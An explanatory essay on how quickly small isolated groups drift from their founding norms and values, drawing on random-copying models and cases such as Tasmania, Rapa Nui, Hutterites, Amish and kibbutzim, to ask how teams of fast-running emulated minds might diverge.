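# Cultural drift in small isolated groups: how fast it happens, and what it implies for fast-running emulated minds

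## What cultural drift is and why emulated minds raise the question

Cultural drift is change in a group's shared norms, speech or values that comes from chance in who copies whom. It is one of several reasons why a small, isolated team might stop sharing the norms of the society it came from. Anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have tried to find out how soon this could happen by studying Antarctic winter crews, astronauts, islanders and closed religious groups. The same question applies to emulated minds, which are copies of human brains that engineers might one day run as computer programs. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than the originals, a small team of them would live through decades together while everyone else lived through a month.

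### Eight people in another building

An office example can define the terms. Suppose that at a firm of 500 people, most of the staff eat lunch together at noon, with juniors and seniors at the same tables, and about three in ten eat at their desks. The founders began the shared lunch because they cared that a junior could tell a senior he was wrong. The firm then sends eight people to a building in another town.

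Lunch at noon is a norm, a behaviour that people in a group expect of each other, with some disapproval for those who don't comply. Candour between ranks is a value, something people care about for its own sake and use to judge norms. The 500 are the parent population, and divergence is any difference that builds up between them and the eight, whatever the cause.

Drift is divergence that comes from chance in who copies whom. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes culture as know-how that passes from one person to another and accumulates over generations, and luck plays a part in who passes what to whom. Suppose one of the eight works through lunch for a fortnight to meet a deadline. The two people who sit nearest copy him, others copy them, and by spring nobody eats at noon. This is drift because nobody preferred the new habit, and the old one might have survived if the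 deadline had fallen on someone at the other end of the room. If the team stopped eating at noon because the new building had no canteen, it would differ from headquarters just as much, but the cause would be the building and not chance in copying.

Some of the difference may exist on the first day. If the firm picks its eight people at random, there is a chance of about 6 percent that none of them is a desk-eater, and about the same chance that five or more of them are. Either way the team starts out unlike the firm before anyone has copied anyone. This is the founder effect: the founders are a small sample, and small samples are often lopsided. (Nobody picks astronauts at random, and nobody would pick people for emulation at random either, so in practice the first-day difference could be a good deal larger than sampling luck alone would make it.)

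Turnover, the replacement of members by newcomers or children, can either slow drift or speed it up. A replacement from headquarters brings the custom of eating lunch at noon, while one from the local town learns the team's lunch habits without ever having seen the original custom.

### Three kinds of change that are easy to confuse

Members of a group can become more alike without the group diverging from the larger one it came from. The eight might arrive with mixed habits and after six months all eat together at noon, which puts them closer to the firm's norm than they were at the start. So evidence that a crew's members have grown more alike isn't enough to show that the crew has diverged.

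To measure divergence, researchers must also measure the parent population at both dates, because it changes too. If headquarters closes its canteen while the eight go on lunching at noon, the team has diverged without changing. This complicates the study of islands and sects, where the outside world has had as many years to change as the group has. It would matter little for a very fast team, because a country changes little in thirty days and nearly all of the divergence would come from changes within the team.

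What the group ultimately cares about can also change. The group could drop the shared lunch but keep the value behind it, since in a room of eight people juniors may argue with seniors all day anyway. It could also keep the lunch, with juniors and seniors still sitting together, for years after the juniors have learned to keep quiet. Norms are therefore a poor guide to values. This is a problem because norms are easier to observe, but changed values are the more serious worry when a team has power over other people.

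Researchers also measure accents, habits and values in different ways. Phoneticians record speakers and measure the frequencies in their vowels, which can reveal shifts too small for the speakers to notice. Researchers can count habits, such as how many days each person came to lunch. For values, they mostly rely on questionnaires, or on choices that require people to give something up. Questionnaires use coarse scales, people shade their answers towards what they think they ought to say, and a group that has changed may read the same question differently. A study that detects a change of accent within months therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast values change. The measures differ too much in sensitivity, and people can pick up an accent without noticing, whereas they usually need some reason or pressure to give up a belief about how to treat others.

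### Hanson's other use of the term

The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" for a different claim, about whole civilisations. A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, summarises the argument he gave in a 2024 talk. He argued that cultures stay fit to survive more through competition with each other than through change within them. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of distinct cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become rarer. Norms therefore keep changing with little to remove the harmful changes, and Hanson reads falling birth rates as a symptom. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) suggested that "maladaptive culture" might be a better name for the problem.

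The drift Hanson describes is probably different from drift in small groups. Chance in copying matters most in small groups and fades in large ones, while Hanson describes populations of millions or billions, and the change he fears could run steadily in one direction. Low fertility in rich countries therefore isn't evidence about eight people in a building, nor would rapid change in an Antarctic crew support Hanson's argument. The two cases are alike in one way, because selection between groups can't correct a harmful norm in a sealed team either. Such a team has no rival culture to lose to and too little calendar time to die out.

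The post also raises the question of whose point of view we should use to judge drift as bad, which applies to groups of any size. It argues that if better-adapted cultures replace a liberal one, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that a very different successor would not preserve. Likewise, how far a small team's culture has diverged doesn't by itself determine whether the change is a loss, because that depends on whose values one uses to judge it.

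### Emulated minds

An emulated mind is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs but doesn't have to produce them through the same internal causes, as an emulation does at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

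The distinction matters because evidence from human groups applies to emulations only if they change for the same reasons people do. Lifelike behaviour doesn't establish that. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. A team of imperfect emulations might similarly pass for the originals in conversation and still respond quite differently to a few decades together.

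Nobody is close to emulating a person. The newest large result, from September 2026, is a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date, but it covers 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. Such a map also omits the exact strength and delay of each connection. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded to a wave of videos of virtual flies playing games by writing that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

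People discuss the social side of the technology anyway, largely because of a proposal to use emulated researchers to speed up work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers fear that this work is going too slowly. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, examines a plan to scan and emulate alignment researchers and then "simply" run them faster, rather than make them more productive. The appeal is that a mind that began as a human may deserve more trust than a language model. *Project "MIRI as a Service"* describes a larger version, which would upload the staff of MIRI, an alignment research institute, along with other productive groups, make thousands of copies, speed them up by orders of magnitude, and perhaps finish the work in years or even months. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*,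 one participant suggests that a small team of early emulations might carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger for everybody.

In all of these plans, a few people do urgent thinking on behalf of humanity. Whether they can be trusted depends on what they care about when they finish, which may differ from what they cared about when they started. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded human would be very powerful and "disconnected from humanity".

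One commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* wrote that his values had changed over ten years of ordinary life, so a much faster copy of him would quickly diverge. Another replied that people usually endorse the ways in which their values change. The first answered that people of course approve of the values they now hold, and that the test is whether the earlier self would have approved of the change. That seems right, and everyone outside a fast-running team is in the position of the earlier self. But the ten-year comparison is weak evidence about the speed of drift. Over ten years a person's job, friends and body change, as does the society around them, and no one can tell from memory how much their values would have changed in isolation.

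### What speed does to the calendar

The speed-up factor, s, is the number of subjective days an emulated mind experiences per calendar day. At s = 1,000, one calendar day is 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, and thirty calendar days are about 82 subjective years.

| Speed-up factor (s) | One calendar hour | One calendar day | Thirty calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 300 days |
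| 100 | 4 days | 100 days | 8.2 years |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 2.7 years | 82 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,700 years | 82,000 years |

The figure of 1,000 is the typical speed in *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book-length forecast of a society of emulations. Hanson expects the cost of running a mind to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed, which is why the table includes the bottom row. He also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, but this forecast is based on general social science, since there are no emulated teams to observe.

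Running fast isolates a team even if its contact with outsiders is unrestricted. At s = 1,000, a colleague outside who takes one minute to answer a question keeps the team waiting for nearly 17 subjective hours, and an hour's phone call takes about six subjective weeks. The team could read everything outsiders had ever written but could hardly converse with them, and people usually find out through conversation that they have become odd.

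Eighty-two subjective years also differ from eighty-two years on an island, where the population replaces most of its members in that time. Expeditions keep the same adults but seldom last more than a year or two. A team of emulations could keep the same members for all eighty-two years, which no human group has done. Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience and would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. If so, such a team might change most in its early decades and then change little. The multiplication gives only the amount of time that passes. Human evidence is needed to estimate how much copying, arguing and forgetting happens in that time, and to judge the value of any scheme for keeping such a team stable.

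There are three main views of what that evidence shows. The first is that chance makes small groups drift fast, because one person's accidental change in a team of eight affects an eighth of the culture. The second is that the choice of founders and the teaching of newcomers matter more than size, as suggested by groups that have kept their founding values for generations. The third comes from people who study group discussion, who expect members who already lean one way to push each other further in that direction. These views differ on four questions that can be checked: whether the change has a direction, whether it outlasts the people who started it, how much outside contact is enough to stop it, and whether its pace depends on years, conversations or generations.

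## The view that small groups drift fast by chance

The case for fast drift is mostly arithmetic, because accidents of copying don't average out in a small group. In 1981, the population geneticists Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman formalized this with equations that biologists already used for genes. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017), they treated cultural change as the sum of selection among variants and random sampling. The arithmetic is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than "small groups change faster".

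### Ten people copying at random

Suppose the office team from earlier has ten people. Five eat lunch at noon and five eat at their desks. In each copying round, every member picks one of the ten at random (possibly themselves) and adopts whatever that person did in the previous round. Nobody prefers either habit.

After one round there are still five noon-eaters on average, but the number is exactly five only about a quarter of the time. It typically differs from five by 1.6 people, or 16 percentage points. In a firm of 500 split evenly, the typical difference is 11 people, or about 2 points. Each round starts from wherever the last one ended, so nothing pulls the number back towards the middle. Eventually the count reaches zero or ten, which is called fixation, and it stays there until somebody invents a new habit.

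To see how fast this happens, measure variety as the chance that two different members have different habits. They can differ only if they copied different people, and the chance that they copied the same person is 1/N. So variety shrinks by the same factor every round:

variety after t rounds = starting variety × (1 − 1/N)^t

A group of ten people loses a tenth of its variety per round and half of it in about 6.6 rounds, while a group of 500 takes about 346 rounds to lose half. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the average time until everyone has the same habit as −2N[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] rounds, where N is the group size and p is one habit's starting share. For two equally common habits, this is about 1.4N, or about 14 rounds for ten people and nearly 700 for 500. The chance that a habit eventually spreads to everyone equals its current share, so if one person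 in a team of ten eats at their desk, there is a one in ten chance that the whole team will end up doing so by luck alone.

As groups lose variety by chance, they also come to differ from one another. If the firm sent out a hundred sealed teams of ten, each split evenly, most would be uniform after twenty rounds or so, about half of them at noon and half at their desks. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, show the same pattern in simulations that all start from an even split. Populations of ten diverge within a few generations, while populations of 10,000 barely change in a hundred, though they eventually diverge just as far.

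Picking the founders at random works like one extra copying round, in which ten people each copy a randomly chosen member of the firm. If one person in ten at the firm has some habit, the chance that none of the ten founders has it is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With fifty founders, the chance is about half of one percent. If the firm has twenty unrelated customs, each with a minority version that a tenth of the staff follow, a team of ten would leave about seven of those versions behind on the first day, and copying would soon remove most of the others.

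### Pots, names and dogs

Archaeologists first looked for this process in real data. Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, argued that some changes in pottery style come from novelties that nobody prefers and from sampling error when potters copy each other. He compared the diversity of decoration on pots from prehistoric Illinois with the diversity that random copying should produce, and concluded that drift accounted for most of the observed diversity.

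Random copying with occasional invention produces a few hugely popular variants and a long tail of rare ones. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, also found this pattern in American first names, patent citations, and the motifs on pots from 7,000-year-old farming settlements in western Germany. Americans use about three and a half times as many different names for women as for men. From that ratio alone, they predicted that the slopes of the two popularity curves would differ by 0.13. The difference in baby-name records was 0.14.

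That result is good, but Stephen Shennan, one of the three, has also found evidence against random copying. In 2001 he and a colleague studied the same German pots with different statistics and found that random copying did not fit. They inferred that later potters favoured rare motifs. Billiard and Alvergne report that a more formal test by Shennan and Anne Kandler also rejected random copying. A long-tailed popularity curve is weak evidence for random copying, since other processes can produce one. The data show that random copying roughly describes some low-stakes choices in villages and nations, but none come from a sealed group of ten, so the claim about very small teams rests on the model.

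### Why smallness does not speed up replacement

So far the model has only used up variety that the founders brought with them. To keep changing, a group needs new variants. Suppose each member has a chance u of inventing one in each round. A group of N people then produces N × u novelties per round. Each begins with one person, so its chance of eventually taking over is 1/N. The long-run rate at which one shared habit replaces another is therefore

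R = N × u × (1/N) = u

and group size cancels out. With u at 1 percent, ten people invent something every ten rounds on average, and one invention in ten succeeds. Five hundred people invent five things per round, and one in 500 succeeds. Both groups replace the habit about once per hundred rounds.

Any member's habit after t rounds can be traced back towards the founding through the chain of people it was copied from. At each step there was a chance u that someone invented a habit instead of copying one. So the probability that the habit is newer than the group is 1 − (1 − u)^t, or 63 percent after a hundred rounds in this example, whether the group has ten members or ten million. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025) develops a general theory from such ancestries. It also cautions that human technologies seem to accumulate unevenly, with sudden cascades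 and sudden losses, so a steady average rate may not describe any particular group well.

Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007), in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*, looked for this independence in popularity charts. In their simulations, the number of new entries on a "top" list depended on its length and the square root of the innovation rate, with no significant effect of population size between 250 and 2,000. Evans (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, remarks that such a square root is reminiscent of a random walk. On the American album chart, 5.6 percent of entries changed per week for over twenty years while the country's population grew a great deal. The simulated populations were all much larger than ten people, but the cancellation above holds at any size.

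The view therefore predicts that a newly sealed team will diverge in a burst as it uses up the variety it started with, then slow to the rate at which its members invent new variants. For ten people, the burst lasts about 14 rounds per trait. Extrapolating from the burst would badly overestimate how far the team had diverged after a thousand rounds.

The cancellation also depends on nobody caring which variant wins. Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, calculated the chance of takeover for other cases. They represent a disadvantage as a higher death rate among people who have the new variant. Multiplying their probabilities by group size gives the replacement rate as a multiple of the innovation rate:

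| How the novelty fares | 25 people | 125 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a preference | 1 | 1 |
| 2% disadvantage | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 11% disadvantage | 0.21 | 0.00003 |
| 11% advantage | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| People copy the local majority | 0.000003 | practically zero |

Aoki and colleagues warn that the figures are good only for comparison, because the assumptions are extreme. A slightly worse variant has a fair chance of taking over a small group and almost none of taking over a larger one. For ten people, their formula gives a variant with the 11 percent disadvantage a rate of about 0.6, not far below the rate for a neutral variant. Improvements spread more often in larger groups, which produce more of them.

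A small group has less representative founders, loses their variety sooner, and lets changes spread that a larger group would have weeded out. But being small doesn't raise the rate at which one custom replaces another that works equally well, which is the part of drift that continues indefinitely.

### When one member does most of the influencing

A group of ten drifts at the rate expected for its size only if everyone is equally likely to be copied. Effective population size corrects for unequal copying by giving the size of an idealised randomly copying group that would drift as fast as the real one. For a group whose numbers stay constant, Deffner and colleagues give it as (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in how many people copy each member, so more unequal influence means a smaller effective size.

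Suppose 70 percent of all copying is of one dominant member of the ten, and the other nine share the rest equally. The chance that two members copied the same person is then 0.7² + 9 × 0.033², or 0.5, the same as in a group of two. So the ten people drift like two, and lose half their variety per round instead of a tenth. Aoki and colleagues modeled the extreme case, in which every newcomer copies a single teacher until the teacher dies. The effective size was about 2.26 for any large group, and their formula gives almost exactly 2 for a group of ten.

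If everyone is equally inventive, a dominant member doesn't change the long-run rate of replacement, but more of the replacements start with that member. In the teacher model with ten people, 55 percent of lasting changes start with the teacher. The 70 percent calculation assumes that the dominant member copies others as often as everyone else does. If dominant members never change their own habits, everyone else ends up with those habits and the group then stops changing. A leader who is easily influenced would make a small team erratic.

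Headcount can also be a poor guide to how fast a group drifts for other reasons. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten people ten generations earlier has an effective size of only about 92, compared with 500 for a population that stayed at 500 throughout. Effective size is below headcount in networks where a few people are heavily copied, and it can be above headcount in networks with tight local clusters. It also differs between traits. A team of ten might pick up slang from everybody but its attitude to honesty from one person. Its slang would then drift as it would in a group of ten, and its attitude to honesty as it would in a group of one or two.

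### Skill loss in Tasmania

The best-known case of a small population losing culture is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit had about 24 items, while people across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, lists what the Tasmanians had lost or never developed, including bone tools, fitted winter clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Bone tools became steadily rarer from 8,000 years ago and then disappeared.

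In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copies usually fall short, by a typical amount α that is larger for harder skills. But people make different mistakes, with a spread β, and now and then somebody does better than the expert by luck. That person becomes the next model. The average change in skill per round is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

so a skill survives only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold climbs steeply with difficulty. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a simulation, puts it at about 639 learners when α/β is 7 and 4,806 when it is 9. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners for any one craft, which would support skills up to a ratio of about 7.3. Ten people could support skills only up to about 2.9.

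People often cite Tasmania's loss of complicated tools as an example of drift, as Lipo, DiNapoli and colleagues (2021) do in *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations*. Henrich argued that drift alone could not explain the loss, because pure drift has no direction. It should affect simple and complicated tools alike, but Tasmanians lost the complicated ones while their stone tools slightly improved. Chance losses should also reverse, since people on a cold island would have thought of warm clothing again at some point in several thousand years. In Henrich's model, people could reinvent a hard skill repeatedly and still lose it, because the next generation would copy it badly.

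The anthropologist Ryan Baldini replied that the size of each learner's network and the rate of copying error matter more than the size of the population. Henrich's equation assumes that every learner can pick out the best craftsman on the whole island, and he explains that a larger population helps by giving each learner more people to choose from. Someone who only ever watches twenty toolmakers gains little from thousands more elsewhere, so Baldini's objection seems right to that extent. It is less reassuring for a team of ten, whose members can't have a network larger than nine. They would have to reduce copying error instead, with manuals, recordings and practice.

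Archaeologists also dispute the facts. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Henrich took this as a loss of fishing, but one critic argued that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Others proposed that giving up fish and winter clothing made sense in the local climate. Henrich replied that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder but has similar food, used bows, nets, fishing spears and sewn capes. Critics of the broader population-size hypothesis say that its notion of complexity is vague and that its assumptions about learning don't match the data. Deffner and colleagues count studies on both sides. One island with a contested record can't settle the question. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his explanation applies to skills that are hard to copy, and rules about when to eat lunch or whom to obey are easy to copy.

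### How Rapa Nui might have kept its variety

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) raises the opposite puzzle. Polynesian voyagers settled it in the 12th or 13th century, its population probably never exceeded about 5,000, and a person can walk its length in a day. Yet styles of obsidian tools and earth ovens varied across the island, and skeletons also differ strongly from place to place.

Lipo and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who copied at random within small communities and only rarely from other communities. They set innovation to zero and gave every community the same starting mix, so any differences had to come from drift. In one set of runs, they divided the population into 200 communities and linked each to 2, 50 or 120 others. After 2,000 steps, the population as a whole kept the most variants when each community had only two links. Dividing the population into more, smaller communities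 also preserved more variants.

Each community of 25 people loses variety very quickly, but different communities lose different variants. One settles on one variant and its neighbour on another, so the island keeps both. In the simulations, cultural F_ST, the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them, was highest where links were fewest. Splitting people into teams has the same effect. If a hundred people form one group and copy until everyone agrees, a variant that a tenth of them started with disappears 90 percent of the time. If they form ten sealed teams with the same starting mix, it disappears from all ten only 35 percent of the time. But the teams no longer agree with each other, and each has lost most of what it started with.

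This account of the island's history is a hypothesis. Nobody knows how many communities the island had, and Lipo and colleagues used the number of stone statue platforms, 150, as an illustration. Local styles fit their account, but would also be expected if communities simply disliked their neighbours.

### Whether values drift like this

Random copying assumes that people have no preference between variants. This is plausible for a pottery motif but much less so for a value, since people use values to decide which things they prefer. Bentley and colleagues say that choices with intrinsic value call for a different model. Even among dog breeds, the popularity of Dalmatians rose too sharply for random copying to explain, and the researchers attributed the rise to the re-release of *101 Dalmatians*. Lewis Binford, who tried to define drift for archaeologists in the 1960s, thought that it could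 account for small differences between artefacts but doubted that it was strong enough to change norms. Billiard and Alvergne want chance to play a larger part in theories of culture, but they think that models borrowed from genetics are the wrong tool.

A defender of the view can reasonably reply that preferences count for less in small groups. As a rule of thumb, in a group of N people, a preference reliably outweighs chance only if it gives a variant an advantage of more than about 1/N. That threshold is 0.2 percent in a firm of 500 but about 10 percent in a team of ten, so a team could lose a custom that all its members mildly liked.

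But for deeply held values, 10 percent is probably a low bar. Someone who believes that juniors should be free to contradict their seniors won't give that up just because they happened to see one colleague keep quiet. People also lean towards the majority, and in the table above a strong lean nearly stops change. Chance has more influence on how a team applies its values, such as how blunt is too blunt, or whether candour or kindness gives way when they conflict. People often have no settled view on such questions until a case comes up. The first few cases may set the custom, and in a team of ten, who handles them could be a matter of luck.

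## The view that small groups can keep their founding values

If one of ten colleagues stops speaking frankly to her seniors, the other nine will notice within a week or two, whereas hardly anybody would in a firm of 500. People who expect small groups to be stable start from this difference. In the drift models, members have many chances to copy a deviation but no way to object to it. In a small group objecting is easy, because everyone knows what everyone else is doing and disapproval is hard to escape. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz (a kind of Israeli commune), recalled that members never spoke to one man about his shirking, but the mood around him at supper was so bad that he was gone the next morning.

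In a group of ten, an old custom needs an advantage of about 10 percent to outweigh chance, and the disapproval of nine colleagues can easily provide it. But people who notice a deviation and could object to it can also copy it. Being small makes a group respond quickly, but the group may either correct the deviation or adopt it. Some religious communities have spent centuries trying to settle in advance how their members will respond.

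### Hutterite colonies

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptize adults rather than infants, and they hold their property in common. They trace their origins to 1528 in Moravia. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* puts their current number at 58,392 people in 544 North American colonies, which have historically had 75 to 150 members each.

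A colony controls its teaching closely. Preachers traditionally read out sermons that their predecessors wrote in the seventeenth century, so a preacher with new opinions has few chances to spread them. Children start at the colony's kindergarten at about three. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they later study the Bible and Hutterite beliefs at its German school, alongside English schooling. If an adult breaks a rule, someone speaks to him directly. If that fails, according to the online encyclopedia Peaceful Societies, the preachers step in, and then the membership summons him and lets him ask forgiveness. If he refuses, he may have to eat alone until he repents. Colonies seldom force anyone out, because they believe that people who leave are damned.

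When a Hutterite colony nears 150 people, it plans for about half of them to move to new land. Among the Lehrerleut, one of the three main Hutterite branches, members cast lots to decide who goes, which makes it harder for like-minded families to end up together in one colony. Seventy-five founders also represent the original colony far better than ten would, though families move together, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

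The Hutterites' best-known value, common property, has lapsed twice in five centuries. They first gave it up in the late seventeenth century. Lutherans whom Austria had driven out of Carinthia revived it in the 1760s, after they met the Hutterites, read the group's old writings and decided to live by them. By 1770 the group numbered about sixty. It gave up common property again in Ukraine in 1819 and revived it around 1859. Of roughly 1,265 Hutterites who moved to what is now South Dakota in the 1870s, only 443 chose to live communally, and today's colonies descend mainly from them.

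Hutterite life has changed in other ways within living memory. Women averaged more than ten children each until the mid-twentieth century, but 4.8 by 1990. The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that some colonies ban television while others allow it, and that many use mobile phones and the internet under varying restrictions. About 98 percent of Hutterites stayed into the 1970s. The retention rate is lower now, and Steven Nolt, whose centre conducted the census, thinks it is similar to the rate in related groups such as the Amish.

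### The Old Order Amish

The Amish split from other Anabaptists in 1693 and live in congregations of 20 to 40 households. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish in 3,285 congregations, and that at least 85 percent of their children join the church.

Each Amish congregation has an Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on dress, work and machines, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When a new device appears, they ask how it would affect families and the congregation. That is why many Amish people are allowed to ride in a car but not own one, and why many keep a telephone in a shed but not in the kitchen. Congregations reach different answers, so a family that finds its Ordnung too strict or too lax can move to another settlement instead of fighting over the rules.

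The Amish are usually baptized in their late teens or early twenties, and anyone may decline. A person who declines sees less of his family, and one who is baptized and later leaves faces excommunication and shunning. The Amish therefore bind only volunteers, although these volunteers grew up knowing little else. Almost nobody joins from outside. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography, told Penn State that he had found only 154 converts in the past seventy or eighty years.

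*Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) describes a large change in work in the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication, but by 1993 a third of the men worked in factories or the lumber trade. The share who farmed had fallen from 31 to 17 percent in twenty years, though scholars and the Amish themselves had long considered farming essential to the Amish way of life. Yet the share of people who left the Amish fell from about 30 percent of those born between 1928 and 1937 to 5 percent of those born between 1958 and 1967. The values that farming was supposed to protect seem to have survived its decline, as far as willingness to stay can measure them.

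### The Rule of Saint Benedict

Unlike the Amish, monks have no children to retain, so the Rule of Saint Benedict has survived for almost 1,500 years entirely through outside recruits. Benedict wrote it in Italy around 530. Its 73 chapters set out when monks pray, eat, work and sleep, how they choose an abbot, and how they deal with offenders. A newcomer spends a year on trial, during which he hears the whole text read aloud three times and may leave if he can't follow it.

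Benedictines still pray together at set hours, hold property in common and elect their abbots, but other provisions of their Rule have lapsed. The Rule allows parents to give young sons to a monastery, a practice that died out in the Middle Ages. It also expects monks to do manual work, which the abbey of Cluny had largely left to servants by the eleventh century. In 1098 a party of monks left another Burgundian abbey and founded Cîteaux, intending to follow the Rule as written. Within two centuries their order had grown rich. As with the Hutterites, practice drifted despite the written text, but later members could return to its exact wording.

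### Communes that lasted and communes that failed

These groups are well known because they lasted, but many others that began with equally firm principles disappeared. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63 percent lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones.

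Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members. They collected records of 83 American communes from the nineteenth century and counted requirements such as giving up alcohol, meat, private possessions or contact with outsiders. The theory was that people who don't intend to cooperate won't make such sacrifices, so those who do make them can trust each other. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones, and the more demanding religious communes lasted longer. Extra demands made no difference in secular communes, so sacrifice alone evidently doesn't hold a group together. Perhaps people follow a demanding rule for longer if they believe that God made it, while members of a secular commune feel free to question its purpose.

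Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000. About 86 percent of the religious communes survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for size, age, land ownership and other factors. But missing data cut the sample in that analysis to 233, and religious communes still had higher estimated survival, so this is weak evidence that religion makes no difference.

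Size did matter, in the wrong direction for anyone who thinks small groups are stable. Survivors averaged 21 members and failures 10. The model implies that doubling a commune's membership raises its odds of surviving by about 39 percent. (Bader and colleagues report a 60 percent gain for every 1 percent of extra members, but they measured size on a logarithmic scale, so the 60 percent applies to a commune about 2.7 times as large.)

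Survival is also a poor measure of how faithful a commune has stayed to its founding values. A commune can last by abandoning its original purpose, or it can keep its creed while its other habits follow the neighbours', as happened with the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) reports that Shakers in the eastern and western United States farmed more like the people around them than like each other.

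### How the kibbutzim gave up equal sharing

Settlers founded the kibbutz Degania in 1910 and most others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members shared income equally, owned no private property, ate in a common dining hall and raised their children together in separate houses. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim gave up equal sharing, even though their members lived in small communities, watched each other closely and held strong convictions. By the beginning of 2010, 192 of roughly 270 kibbutzim had adopted a reformed model, according to The Forward's *The Kibbutz at 100*. *Collective and Hybrid Kibbutzim* (Getz and Goldemberg, 2026) counts only 33, or 12.5 percent of the total, that were still wholly or partly collective at the end of 2025. Four of the 33 have already decided to change.

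The economist Ran Abramitzky explained the change through incentives in *The Limits of Equality* (2008). Equal sharing insures everyone against bad luck, but the most productive members can earn more elsewhere, so they are the most likely to leave. Common property discouraged them from leaving, because anyone who left gave up a share in the kibbutz's wealth. In the late 1980s many kibbutzim ran into debts they couldn't repay, so members had less to lose by leaving. A high-tech boom in the 1990s then raised what able people could earn in the cities.

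Kibbutzim that stayed richer were more likely to keep equal sharing. Those in the more socialist of the two main federations were also more likely to keep it, by almost 20 percentage points, which suggests that conviction helped too. But Abramitzky found that smaller kibbutzim were no more likely to keep it than larger ones.

Conviction also faded from one generation to the next, since the founders had chosen the kibbutz and their descendants were born into it. Seven of the 33 collective kibbutzim are now hybrids, in which older members keep the collective arrangements and newcomers join on reformed terms. Equal sharing there will end when the older members die. Nearly all the collective kibbutzim still serve lunch in the dining hall, though 21 of the 33 charge for meals.

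### When following tradition pays

The kibbutzim suggest that founding values last for as long as circumstances reward them. The economist Nathan Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, presents a simple model of this idea. Each generation chooses between two actions, one of which suits the current state of the world. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, after which either state is equally likely. Traditionalists copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Everyone else pays a cost κ to find out which action is right. If x is the share of traditionalists, the average payoffs are

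investigators: β − κ

traditionalists: β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ))

Traditionalists do well when they are rare, because they mostly copy people who have checked. As they become common they increasingly copy each other, and their payoff falls. The two payoffs are equal when

x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

so some people will follow tradition whenever κ/β is greater than Δ. Suppose that finding out costs a fifth of what being right is worth. If the chance of a shock is 5 percent per generation, 79 percent of people end up as traditionalists. At 15 percent only 29 percent do, and at 20 percent nobody does. Tradition also slows adjustment, because a share x^t of people are still doing the old thing t generations after a change. With 79 percent traditionalists, that is nearly half after three generations.

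The model explains why people might sensibly keep a custom whose purpose they don't know. In one of Nunn's examples, Latin American cooks boiled maize with limestone or ash for centuries without knowing that this prevents pellagra, a vitamin deficiency disease.

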